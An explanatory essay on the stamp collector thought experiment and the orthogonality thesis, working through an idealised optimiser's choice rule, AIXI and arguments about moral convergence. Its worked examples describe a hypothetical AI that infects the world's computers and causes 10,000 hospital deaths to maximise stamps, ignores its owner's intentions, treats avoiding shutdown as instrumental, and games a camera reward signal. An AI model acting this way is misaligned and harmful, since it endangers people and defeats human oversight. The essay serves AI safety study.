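# The stamp collector thought experiment: would a perfectly informed optimiser adopt moral goals?

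## What is the stamp collector, and how does it choose?

The stamp collector is a thought experiment about an artificially intelligent machine that can predict the consequences of anything it might do and always does whatever will result in the most stamps. Nick Hay, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set it out in a short article called "The Stamp Collecting Device", and the science communicator Rob Miles retold it on YouTube in 2015.

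Philosophers and AI researchers use the stamp collector to debate how intelligence relates to morality. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The opposing view, moral convergence, holds that sufficiently intelligent agents end up with moral final goals, whatever goals they started with. The stamp collector is an awkward case for moral convergence because it knows as much as any agent could and still has a trivial goal. Much of the debate depends on small details of the collector's design.

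### Hay's device

The Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *Nick J. Hay, M.S* reproduces the design. An avid stamp collector and AI enthusiast decides to build a device that will collect stamps. The device runs for one year and sends and receives packets over the internet. Packets are the small blocks of data into which computers break up everything they transmit, including emails, bank transfers and computer viruses. The device contains a model of the universe that gives the likelihood of each state of the world, predicts which packets will arrive and simulates the effects of the packets the device sends.

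The device then considers every sequence of packets it could send. For each one, it uses the model to work out the state of the world at the end and counts the stamps collected. It sends the sequence with the highest count.

The stamp collector can act on the world only by sending packets, but these let it do anything a person could do from a keyboard, and many things no person would think of typing. Stamps are counted only at the end, so those that exist in month six and burn in month eleven add nothing to the total. Anything else that happens along the way matters only if it changes the final number of stamps.

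Hay expected readers to object that infecting the internet to collect stamps seems stupid, so the device would realise its owner had something else in mind. They might also ask whether it would consider a better goal than collecting stamps, or whether 170,000 stamps would be enough. He answered each objection by pointing to the design, which the reader has in full. "It doesn't ask itself questions," he wrote. It selects the output that maximises the number of stamps, and analogies with human beings are a poor guide to it. The story ends when the owner switches the device on and "the world stops, filled with stamps."

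The answer is effective against the assumption that the machine would have second thoughts as a human might. The device could reconsider its goal only if its design included a step for doing so, and it doesn't. A good enough model of the universe would include the owner's intentions, since the owner is part of the universe, but the design never compares a plan with those intentions.

Hay also says that the device doesn't think at all, so a critic can reply that it isn't intelligent and is therefore no guide to what intelligent agents would do. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the orthogonality thesis, answers by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals effectively in general situations, whatever the inner process looks like. The essay suggests that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" (skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends)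 would be a better term. By that standard the device is as intelligent as anything can be, since, by its own predictions, no other sequence of packets would do better. A critic who wants "intelligence" to cover more, such as the ability to examine one's goals, then has to explain why an agent so good at achieving its goals must also have that ability.

### Miles's version and the vocabulary of agents

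Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, published Miles's eight-minute version on 17 June 2015. *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), an episode listing on TheTVDB, describes the video as being about the danger of assuming that general artificial intelligence will be the same as human intelligence, with the "deadly stamp collector" as the example. The listing therefore presents Hay's remark about human analogies as the main message.

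Miles added the idea that the device is an example of *general* AI. Less than seven weeks earlier, he had devoted an episode to generality in intelligence, which TheTVDB's *Holy Grail of AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2020) lists under 1 May 2015. He explained the idea at more length in a later podcast interview, *51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), where he said that narrow and general AI lie on a spectrum. Stockfish plays only chess. AlphaZero is a single algorithm that can learn chess, Go or shogi, and MuZero handles those and Atari games as well. At the far end, one can picture a general AI as a narrow AI whose domain is physical reality. On this picture, the stamp collector is like a chess program that acts on the world instead of a board and aims for stamps instead of checkmate.

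Miles added that no agent could be competent in every conceivable environment, because some are so chaotic that an agent's actions have no correlation with what happens next. The actual universe is regular enough for prediction to work, and an agent that acts well in it is general enough. Hay's model of the universe also depends on this regularity, because a stamp collector that could predict nothing would have no reason to prefer one packet to another.

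In the same interview, Miles defined an agent as a thing that has a goal and chooses actions to further it. His simplest example was a thermostat, which turns on the heating or the air conditioning to keep a room at a set temperature. Miles conceded that there is little point in calling a thermostat an agent, because describing its wiring explains just as much. The word is more useful for a chess program, which chooses moves to bring about checkmate, and for a system that acts in the world by choosing which packets to send across a network.

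A *world model* is the part of such a system that predicts what would follow from each action. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. For the stamp collector, that number is the count of stamps. An *optimiser* is a system that searches possible actions for the one whose predicted outcome scores highest. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) describes a different machine with the same design, a robot that builds its world model from sensory data.

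Stamps are the device's final goal. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps to reach a final goal. For a stamp collector, obvious candidates are money, computing power and not being switched off. Hay's design doesn't list any of these, and the device never adopts "get money" as an aim. It compares whole sequences. Someone watching the winning sequence would see money arrive before stamps and could fairly call the money an instrumental goal, but they would be describing the plan, not a part of the program.

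### The choice rule

All of this fits in one line:

**a\* = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | a) × stamps(s)**

The action *a* is a complete sequence of packets for the year. The outcome *s* is a complete state of the world at the end of the year, including where every stamp is and who is still alive. P(s | a) is the probability the world model assigns to outcome *s* if the device sends sequence *a*, and these probabilities add up to 1 for each sequence. Stamps(s) is the number of stamps collected in that outcome. Multiplying P(s | a) by stamps(s) for each outcome and adding up the results (Σ) gives the expected number of stamps for that sequence. "Argmax" selects the action with the largest total, which is called *a\**.

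Hay's wording is a little looser than this formula. He says that the model captures how likely each state is, but then refers to "the final state" as if each sequence led to only one. The formula weights each outcome by its probability, which is the standard approach. When the model is certain of the outcome, the formula reduces to Hay's description.

The formula represents the device's knowledge of the world with P(s | a) and its goal with stamps(s). A better world model makes the probabilities more accurate but does not change stamps(s).

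Suppose the device has only three plans to choose from, and that a newly printed stamp counts as a stamp. The figures are invented, except for the 170,000, which is Hay's.

| Plan | Possible results | Expected stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Buy stamps at online auctions | 90% chance of 1,000; 10% chance of 200 | 920 |
| Write to collectors everywhere and talk them into donating | 80% chance of 200,000; 20% chance of 50,000 | 170,000 |
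| Infect the world's computers and run every printer | 1% chance of 1,000,000,000; 99% chance of none | 10,000,000 |

If the infection works, it also brings down hospital systems, and 10,000 people die. If it fails, engineers catch it early, nobody is harmed, and the owner unplugs the device, which collects no stamps that year.

The device sends the infection because that plan's expected total is nearly 59 times that of the letters to collectors, even though it will almost certainly fail. The infection would have the higher expected total as long as its chance of success stayed above about one in 5,900.

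The world model correctly predicts the deaths, which are part of every outcome in which the infection succeeds. But stamps(s) is a billion for those outcomes, and would also be a billion for an outcome with the same stamps and no deaths. The device does not weigh the deaths against the stamps, because deaths have no term in the sum.

Harm can still affect the choice indirectly. The 99% chance of failure comes from people who would resist the plan. If they responded faster, the device might choose the letters instead. By the same calculation, it would keep the workers at a printing plant alive as long as their work added to the stamp count.

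To make the deaths matter in themselves, the owner would have to change the utility function. It could be stamps(s) − k × deaths(s), where *k* is the number of stamps that one death cancels out. The infection now has an expected score of 10,000,000 − 100k, because a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths comes to 100 expected deaths. Once *k* is above 98,300, the score drops below 170,000 and the device writes to collectors. With *k* at 50,000, it would still send the infection. The world model and the search are the same in all these cases.

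In his conversation with Byford, Miles doubted that a worthier quantity than stamps would be safe to maximise. Even if somebody managed to specify human happiness, he said, the world in which people are happiest might be one in which everyone is on a heroin drip, and few people want that world. He connected this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the writer of a utility function forgets to include something, a strong optimiser will exploit the omission when doing so raises the score.

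Hay asks whether 170,000 stamps would be enough. In the formula, each additional stamp adds as much utility as the one before. In the blog post *Paperclip Maximizer vs Stamp Collector*, Panasenco calls this constant marginal utility and contrasts it with diminishing marginal utility, where each further stamp adds less. If the utility of an outcome were the square root of its stamp count, the letters to collectors would score about 402 and the infection about 316, so the device would write the letters. Such a device favours long shots less, but it gives no more weight to people's lives. If the chance of a successful infection rises from 1% to 2%, the infection scores about 632 and the device chooses it again, with the same 10,000 deaths.

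### The search is impossible, and what follows from that

No real machine could choose this way. A full-sized packet on an ordinary network carries 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, so it has 2 to the power 12,000 possible contents, a number with 3,613 digits. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81 digits. A device that sent one packet a second for a year would have about 2 to the power 378 billion sequences to compare. For each one, its model would have to simulate the whole world, including the device itself, to the end of the year.

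Even this count is too low for a device with an uncertain world model. A plan fixed in advance can't respond to the packets that come back, so the device would do better with a rule for what to send after every possible reply. There are far more such rules than sequences.

Extreme idealisation is normal in this part of computer science. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal agent. *Dreams of AIXI* describes it as searching all the programs that correctly predict the observations so far and favouring the shorter ones, with a weight that halves for each additional bit of length. No computer can run the full version, because no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). A version with a time limit is computable. AIXI includes an account of where its predictions come from, whereas Hay gives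 his device a finished model. Hay knew the field well, having earned his bachelor's degree with *Optimal Agents* and written on Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI.

The stamp collector could not be built, but it can still be a good counterexample to the claim that any agent with enough knowledge and enough skill at choosing means would pursue what is morally right. This claim covers every such agent, so one coherent description of an agent that has the knowledge and the skill but pursues stamps is enough to refute it. The size of the search limits what engineers can build, but it doesn't make the description contradictory.

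The same reasoning doesn't show how likely such a machine is. Real systems can't search everything, so they have to learn from limited data and take shortcuts. The process that makes them competent may also shape what they pursue. A critic can therefore accept that Hay's device is possible in principle but deny that any AI people build will resemble it.

A more ambitious critic will question whether the description is coherent. Hay stipulates that the device scores outcomes only by stamps. If fully grasping the moral facts necessarily brought some motivation with it, nothing could have both a perfect world model and a utility function that only counts stamps. The formula would then describe something impossible in a much stronger sense than the one involving packets. Repeating the formula won't answer this critic, who denies that knowledge and goals can be separated in the way the formula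 requires. But the formula does make the disagreement precise. Anyone who expects the device to become moral has to explain how something in P(s | a) could alter stamps(s), or what further part an intelligent agent must have that Hay left out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's more famous paperclip maximiser is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which would turn everything within reach into them. Panasenco treats it and the stamp collector as illustrations of the same thesis, for which it doesn't matter whether the object is a stamp or a paperclip.

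Hay's world model covers people as thoroughly as it covers paper and ink. To predict the packets that will arrive, it has to predict what people will write, and people write a great deal about right and wrong. The model would therefore include every published moral argument, the replies to each, and what the owner would say on learning about the hospitals. A perfect model might also include any moral truths that nobody has discovered yet. The formula uses all of this only to predict stamps more accurately.

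## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and why believe it?

Bostrom (2012) gives the standard wording of the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a logically possible agent. The stamp collector is a point at the far end of the intelligence axis, with collecting stamps as its final goal. Bostrom's examples include an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates the digits of pi for ever.

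He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to evaluate an agent's goals as well as how it pursues them.

Bostrom qualifies both "any level of intelligence" and "any goal" with "more or less" because he allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to the process that chooses its actions, and that connection may require some intelligence. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

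Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, goes further in *General purpose intelligence* and says the thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would become if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement is a true sentence of mathematics that a given system of reasoning can't prove, so the statement this agent has to prove changes whenever the agent becomes more intelligent. Armstrong also excludes goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal of manageable complexity that doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence, which clearly includes counting stamps.

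In the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), the philosopher John Danaher noticed that the memory exception applies only to unintelligent agents. He asked whether, if some goals are too complicated for such agents, others might be incompatible with high intelligence. Moral convergence is a claim that some goals are incompatible in this way, and Bostrom's caveats don't rule it out.

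### Possible, easy, buildable, likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What it means for the stamp collector | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A highly intelligent agent that pursues only stamps could exist | A proof that no such agent can exist |
| No extra difficulty | An agent that pursues stamps for their own sake can be as good at getting them as an agent with some other reason to get them | Evidence that having stamps as a final goal makes an agent plan worse |
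| Buildable | People who could build a superintelligent machine could build one with this goal | An obstacle that affects every workable method of building one |
| Likely | People will probably build a machine with this goal or another that ignores morality | Evidence about what developers want and what their methods produce |

A clock whose hands run anticlockwise shows how these claims differ. Such a clock is possible, its mechanism is no more complicated than an ordinary clock's, and any clockmaker could make one, but hardly any clocks run that way.

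Bostrom's thesis is that such agents are possible. He says in a footnote that this doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to produce the intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article for AI researchers, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, for every tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. A goal is tractable if an agent could work out how to achieve it with a feasible amount of computation. The strong form adds that the agent doesn't have to be twisted, inefficient or unable to examine itself, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

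### Is such an agent possible?

The earliest argument on Yudkowsky's list appeals to the number of possible minds. Human minds are much alike, even when they seem very different to other humans. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose brains would look nearly identical side by side. Possible minds vary far more. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible descriptions, and a claim that no mind has a certain property has that many chances to be wrong.

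The problem with the argument is that it works equally well for any property, so it supports the existence of a brilliant mind that believes that 2 + 2 = 5 as much as that of a brilliant stamp collector. Yudkowsky admits this, and says that someone who doubts the thesis should take the argument to support only a very weak version of the thesis. A reader commenting on *Orthogonality Thesis*, the copy of the article on the explanatory website Arbital, compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers, when in fact none of them does.

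The same reader raised circular preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle forever. Defenders of orthogonality usually say that circular preferences don't count as a goal. The reader replied that there may be other restrictions nobody has discovered yet. The thesis is true by definition, and so uninformative, if "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent can have, but it may well be false if the phrase means any goal that people can't currently rule out. A reply in the thread pointed out that the thesis keeps its practical uses if one considers only agents without circular preferences. That is fair, and the restricted thesis still covers the stamp collector, because ranking outcomes by number of stamps is consistent. The size of the space of minds is still a poor reason to believe the thesis. At best,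 that argument stops people from thinking of AI as a single species with its own typical desires.

Another approach is to describe the agent and see whether the description makes sense. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher said that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser seems logically consistent, because "We can imagine — can't we? — a machine with that goal" and a great ability to pursue it. But people can imagine impossible things when they leave out the details that would reveal a contradiction. For example, it is easy to picture a box that reports whether any given program will ever stop, though no such box can exist because the halting problem is unsolvable.

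Danaher's 2012 post shows why someone might press this objection, though he doesn't press it himself because he is more interested in whether moral beliefs could motivate a machine. He reconstructs Bostrom's basic argument in three steps: if two properties are orthogonal, either can vary without the other; intelligence and final goals are orthogonal; therefore any level of intelligence can coexist with any final goal. The argument depends on the second step, which Bostrom never formally defends, though he answers objections to it.

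The best reply is to specify such an agent formally, as Hay's rule for choosing packets does. There are finitely many sequences of packets, and each has an expected score, so at least one has the highest score. The rule therefore picks out an action for any goal that gives each outcome a number within fixed limits. We can check this without imagining the machine's inner life. Yudkowsky appeals to formulas of this sort, which define agents with unlimited computing power that can optimise any given goal.

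### AIXI

Armstrong uses AIXI, Hutter's optimal agent. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. For each possible course of action, it takes the programs that fit its past observations and rewards, works out the future rewards each one predicts, and calculates their weighted average. It then performs the first action of the course with the highest average, and recalculates at the next step.

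AIXI's rewards come from outside it, so somebody could issue them for stamps, healthy people or chess games, and AIXI would learn and plan in the same way. Armstrong concludes that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI would pursue the signal at least as well as any other agent, to within a fixed amount. He also offers a more old-fashioned design, in which a supercomputer outside the universe knows the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside it.

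A reader of the draft of *General purpose intelligence* objected that AIXI can maximise only what arrives on its reward channel. If a camera counted stamps and sent AIXI the total, AIXI would maximise the reading, and a photograph of a billion stamps held in front of the lens would work as well as real stamps. This is hard to fix by giving AIXI a rule for counting the stamps in its models of the world. Those models are programs of every possible form, and a program can predict the camera's signals perfectly without containing anything that corresponds to a stamp.

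Yudkowsky's article makes the same point about AIXI-tl, the computable version. Its goals can only be about its sensory data, so it would be difficult to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds in its surroundings. He doesn't think this hurts the thesis, which requires only that at least one possible agent has that goal.

AIXI is therefore a good counterexample to moral convergence, because an agent that cares only about its reward signal is no more moral than one that cares only about stamps. But it is a poor example of a stamp collector. Hay's device is a better one, because its ready-made model contains stamps to count.

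### One planner, three goals

The earlier example gave the stamp collector three plans: buying stamps at auction, writing to collectors, and infecting the world's computers to run every printer. Suppose the device now has a fourth plan, which is to warn hospitals about the weaknesses it has found in their software that the infection would exploit. Suppose also that the 10,000 people who would die in a successful infection would otherwise be in good health by the end of the year. The new figures are invented, like the old ones.

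| Plan | Expected stamps | Expected change in the number of people in good health |
|---|---|---|
| Buy stamps at auction | 920 | 0 |
| Write to collectors | 170,000 | 0 |
| Infect the world's computers | 10,000,000 | −100 |
| Warn the hospitals | 0 | +2,000 |

The device infects the computers when its utility function counts stamps, but it would warn the hospitals if the owner changed the function to count people in good health. Its world model, search and expert knowledge would stay the same, since it has to understand the weaknesses in hospital software whether it exploits them or reports them.

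The second device isn't necessarily moral. It would cut short any number of unhealthy lives if that left more healthy people at the end of the year. It is also harder to specify, because "in good health" needs a definition, while a stamp is fairly easy to recognise. But once someone supplies the definition, the planner doesn't need a new kind of intelligence to use it.

One of Yudkowsky's stranger goals for a planner is to make the SHA-512 result for a complete description of the universe come out as all zeros as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any data into a string of 512 ones and zeros, and the smallest change in the data scrambles the result. Hay's device, with its exact model and unlimited computing power, could in principle test every sequence of packets. But a planner of realistic size would estimate the same chance of success for every plan at any given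 moment, about one in 2 to the power 512, so it would have no reason to prefer any of them.

Some goals would be unachievable even with unlimited searching. A commenter in *Superintelligence 9* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested the example of computing a thousand digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. Because of the halting problem, no general procedure can keep producing its digits. Yudkowsky adds the contradictory goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

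These goals don't refute Yudkowsky's version of the thesis, because he says only that an agent is as tractable as its goal. Armstrong even allows that an agent could hold an impossible goal. An agent set on disproving a basic rule of classical logic would soon realise it had to prove logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. Stamps and human health present no such problem, because people already know a good deal about how to get more of both.

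### Aliens who pay for stamps

Yudkowsky bases his argument for the strong form on the fact that people could pursue stamps if they had to. He imagines rich aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip that anyone makes, and the same story works for stamps. People would have to work out how many stamps a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces a lot of them, and they are capable of both. They would also remember to eat, maintain their machines and do research that might lead to better printing presses, since all of these would bring in more stamps.

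Both questions are factual, so their answers don't depend on why someone asks. An agent that wanted stamps for their own sake could therefore ask them too, and plan just as well without being paid. It wouldn't need intrinsic curiosity about physics to study it. If a critic can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually produce more stamps, a sufficiently intelligent stamp collector can see it too.

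The argument is strong on prediction and planning, since it shows that an intelligent search can be aimed at stamps. But a person who prints stamps for alien money already has other final goals, such as a comfortable life, and these can keep her sane, interested and on task. The argument assumes that her skill would survive if stamps replaced those goals. Someone who believes that a great mind would notice how pointless stamps are will reject this assumption, because the paid worker has a reason to make stamps beyond the stamps themselves.

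Yudkowsky treats the strong form as a claim about minds that could turn out to be wrong, rather than one true by definition. It would be false if an agent could want stamps only if some defect hid their pointlessness from it, and that defect made it less intelligent than the paid worker. It would also be in doubt if agents had special difficulty keeping any goal except kindness to all thinking beings.

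In the comments on Arbital, he suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think, say, 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equal technology. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high. The only robust argument he saw was that orthogonality probably holds for agents with unlimited computing power, and we can learn nothing about efficiency from such agents.

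Christiano described some ways in which the strong form might fail. A powerful system may contain many internal processes, some of which tend to multiply for their own benefit. A stamp collector would have to spend effort keeping them working on stamps, while a system whose only goal was to spread its own influence could let them grow. Useful methods of computation may also be better suited to goals about sensory data, so redirecting them towards stamps in the outside world would use some of the machine's resources. Or perhaps a goal has to shape behaviour at every level of a system, in which case complicated goals would take more resources to pursue than simple ones.

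None of these problems would turn a stamp collector into a moral agent. If anything, they would be worse for machines with human values, because those values are more complicated than a goal about stamps. Christiano thought that orthogonality was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, and that most plausible failures would be bad news.

He didn't think a small loss of efficiency would be catastrophic, either. In his rough model, two AI projects compete and the more productive one wins. If productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of winning.

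### What someone who denies the thesis has to believe

Armstrong defends the thesis by examining what denying it would imply. If no efficient agent in the real world could have some goal G, then a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources, who also had goal G, would fail to build such an agent. So would a human society that spent a million years on the task with plenty of training and money. No system of rewards could train an intelligent machine to pursue G, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinary. He thinks anyone who denies the thesis must also say that a rich and highly motivated human society couldn't achieve G by its own efforts, which he believes contradicts everything we know about people.

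The list is a weaker argument than it looks. If an agent is impossible, every attempt to build it will fail, however long the builders take, just as every attempt to square the circle with a ruler and compass will fail. Armstrong admits that the later claims all follow from denying that such an agent can exist, and says he lists them to show how strong that denial is. The claim about human society also needs an extra assumption. A society that collects stamps under threat has survival as its final goal, so its success doesn't show that an agent could have stamps as a final goal.

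Armstrong also has more specific arguments about machines that people could build. He says that people who can build human-level AI could probably give it any goal a human being has ever had, and these include the goals of saints, serial killers and foot fetishists. To give a machine a goal that no human has had, they could add a part that, for example, counts stamps and erases the rest of the machine if the total is too low. The rest only has to be intelligent and want to survive. Armstrong counts a system as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points, so for him the combined machine would have stamps as its goal, even though the part that plans aims only to survive.

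Armstrong's argument for superintelligent machines relies on an Oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If people connected it to a human-level AI whose goal is to collect stamps, that AI could ask what would result from each available action and then choose the one that leads to the most stamps. Together they would form a superintelligent stamp collector. Anyone who thinks people couldn't build one must think that they couldn't build an Oracle or that they couldn't connect it to a machine with the wrong goal.

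This argument is better than the list because it specifies the parts and how they fit together. It is also very close to Hay's design, with the Oracle as the world model. But the argument depends on an Oracle that answers questions for anyone who asks. If people could make a machine that predicts so well only by giving it goals of its own, the machine might refuse to help or give misleading answers.

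A commenter on the draft suggested a hypothesis that would make several of Armstrong's "extraordinary" claims true together. Perhaps a machine needs philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain level, and that same ability reliably leads it to settle on one particular goal. Armstrong replied that this was possible but very unlikely, and asked why anyone would find it more convincing than the same story about mathematical ability. The commenter answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness and might come to see most goals as arbitrary. This is a guess about minds that nobody has seen, but it shows that the claims are not independent, because a single surprising fact about intelligence could make many of them true.

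Armstrong mainly argues against convergence, which he defines as the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. He makes the claim sound absurd by asking instead whether all "superefficient algorithms" would perform the same task. He also borrows an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is a little unfair, since a chess computer has no information about hunger. The stamp collector is a harder test for believers in convergence because it is fully informed about hunger.

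However, Armstrong is arguing against an extreme position. Someone could agree that people could build a superintelligence with almost any goal and still expect nearly all real ones to be benevolent. A reader of the draft warned that AI researchers would say this and feel that Armstrong was attacking a straw man. Armstrong promised to add a disclaimer, and in the published version he says that the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals.

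### From possible to likely

The word "orthogonal" makes this more moderate opponent easy to overlook. Danaher explained in 2012 that mathematicians use the word for lines at right angles, while statisticians and computer scientists use it for properties that vary independently. Height and weight can be plotted on perpendicular axes, and almost any combination of the two could occur, but tall people still tend to be heavier. A reader who takes the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated is attributing a stronger claim to Bostrom than he argued for.

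The chance that a superintelligent machine will have a deadly goal depends on how developers build it. They choose what to aim for, and most of them want to survive. They may still fail, and how likely that is depends on their methods, which produce some results more easily than others. Even if we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, and only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, it doesn't follow that the machine will almost certainly have a deadly one. To conclude that, we would have to assume that nobody chooses the machine's goal and that it is drawn at random from all the possibilities.

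Bostrom also claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If he is right, that is a reason to expect simple goals more than human-like ones. But this is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't support it. Bostrom's claim may be false for machines that learn their goals from human examples instead of having a programmer write them in.

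Armstrong's draft had a section on how the thesis would change over time. He expected the range of likely goals to narrow as researchers learned more about how real AI systems work. Just before the first human-level AI, people would still be able to say that any goal was possible in theory, but the machine would probably have either the goal its designers wanted or one of a few specific mistakes. Until then, he thought, researchers would know too little to narrow the range. A commenter objected that if this meant treating every goal as equally probable, it was clearly wrong. The published version does not include the section.

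Müller quotes Bostrom's thesis as a premise in the argument that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. The argument needs this premise because a superintelligence that was bound to be ethical would pose no such threat. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee safety, but estimating the probability of disaster requires further premises about who will build the machine and how.

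Danaher suspects that some version of moral convergence may be right, but because so much is at stake, he recommends proceeding for now "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. His advice makes sense even if the thesis is improbable. A developer who gave it only a one-in-ten chance would still have good reason to check what a superintelligent machine was trying to do before switching it on.

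## Would knowing the moral facts give it moral motives?

The most direct argument that the stamp collector would become moral starts from how much it knows. Its world model is complete, so if some actions really are wrong, it should know which ones. Perhaps an agent that truly knows an action is wrong will be reluctant to do it. The argument has four steps:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A perfectly informed agent knows them.
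3. Knowing them motivates the agent to act on them.
4. That motive outweighs the drive for stamps.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung discusses a closely related argument, which he credits to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In Häggström's version, a superintelligence is bound to be moral if there are objective moral truths, agents can know them, and anyone who judges an action right is motivated to do it. This version has no separate step about how strong the motive is, though Dung points out that on many views other motives can defeat that motive.

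The argument needs all four steps to be true. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of being true if the earlier steps are true would give all four together only about a 41% chance.

### Are there moral facts?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Anti-realists deny this in different ways. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe facts, but that no such facts exist, just as there are no witches. Expressivists think that someone who says "stealing is wrong" is expressing an attitude towards stealing, such as disapproval.

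Most philosophers are moral realists. In the latest survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, conducted in 2020, 62% of philosophers favoured moral realism and 26% favoured anti-realism (*Survey Results*). Dung reports similar figures, 65% and 26%, for specialists in metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether any are true.

Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists think they are facts about the natural world, such as what makes people's lives go well. Non-naturalists think they are a separate kind of fact, more like mathematical facts. When PhilPapers asked a smaller group about this, 32% chose naturalist realism and 27% non-naturalism.

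J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, rejected moral facts partly because of the third step. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that an objective good would have to be something that anyone who knew about it would pursue, and that such a thing would be very strange. A realist can answer that moral facts don't have to motivate everyone who knows them, but then the realist can't rely on the facts alone to change the stamp collector's goals.

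*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a blog post also published on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, defends the argument from knowledge. The blogger gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. He then adds a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so we may as well act as if it is true. He gives the wager a 50% chance of being sound, which leaves a 7.5% chance that both fail, so he raises his figure for realism to 92.5%.

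The second figure is a mistake. A wager can give people a reason to act as if there were moral facts, but it can't make those facts more likely to exist. A machine can't learn facts that don't exist, so the relevant figure is still 85%. A LessWrong reader also rejected the premise that nothing matters without moral facts, since people who deny moral realism can still want humanity to survive.

If the anti-realists are right, there are no moral facts for the stamp collector to know, just as there is no largest prime number for a perfect mathematician to know. The device would still know what every person believes about right and wrong. So assuming perfect knowledge establishes the second step only if the first is true.

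### Would a perfectly informed agent know them?

If there are moral facts, and "perfectly informed" means knowing every fact, the second step is true by definition. But Hay stipulated only a model that predicts what will happen in the world. Whether such a model contains the moral facts depends on what those facts are like.

Suppose the naturalists are correct and the right action is the one that leaves people best off. The device's model predicts how each sequence of packets would affect everybody's health and happiness, so the device has all the information it needs to identify the right action.

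If moral facts are non-natural, it is harder to see why the stamp collector's model of the world would include them. Two models could make the same predictions about the effects of every packet it might send, and about everything anyone will ever write on ethics, while one implied that lying is always wrong and the other that it sometimes isn't. The collector would get the same number of stamps with either model. A perfect predictor could therefore have false moral beliefs, or none.

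David Hume gave a reason to think that ordinary facts won't fill this gap. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morality begin with what *is* the case and then suddenly, without explanation, move to what people *ought* to do. In an example from Yudkowsky's article on Arbital, we can see that the sun is shining and work out that it is warmer outside, but to conclude that we ought to go out, we need a further premise, such as that it is better to be warm than cold.

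If Hume is right, the device can't deduce moral truths from its model of the physical world without at least one moral premise. His claim is only about deduction, so it leaves open whether moral truths can be known in some other way and whether an agent that knew them would care.

The blogger thinks that a powerful machine would find moral truths by reasoning, just as it would find mathematical ones. To take over the world, it would have to understand calculus, and it would know that there can't be a married bachelor. Nobody learns these truths by observation. If the machine can work them out, he argues, it can also work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. He compares a paperclip maximiser to a mind that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it rejects. He thinks we can imagine such a mind but wouldn't expect a good general reasoner to be like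 that.

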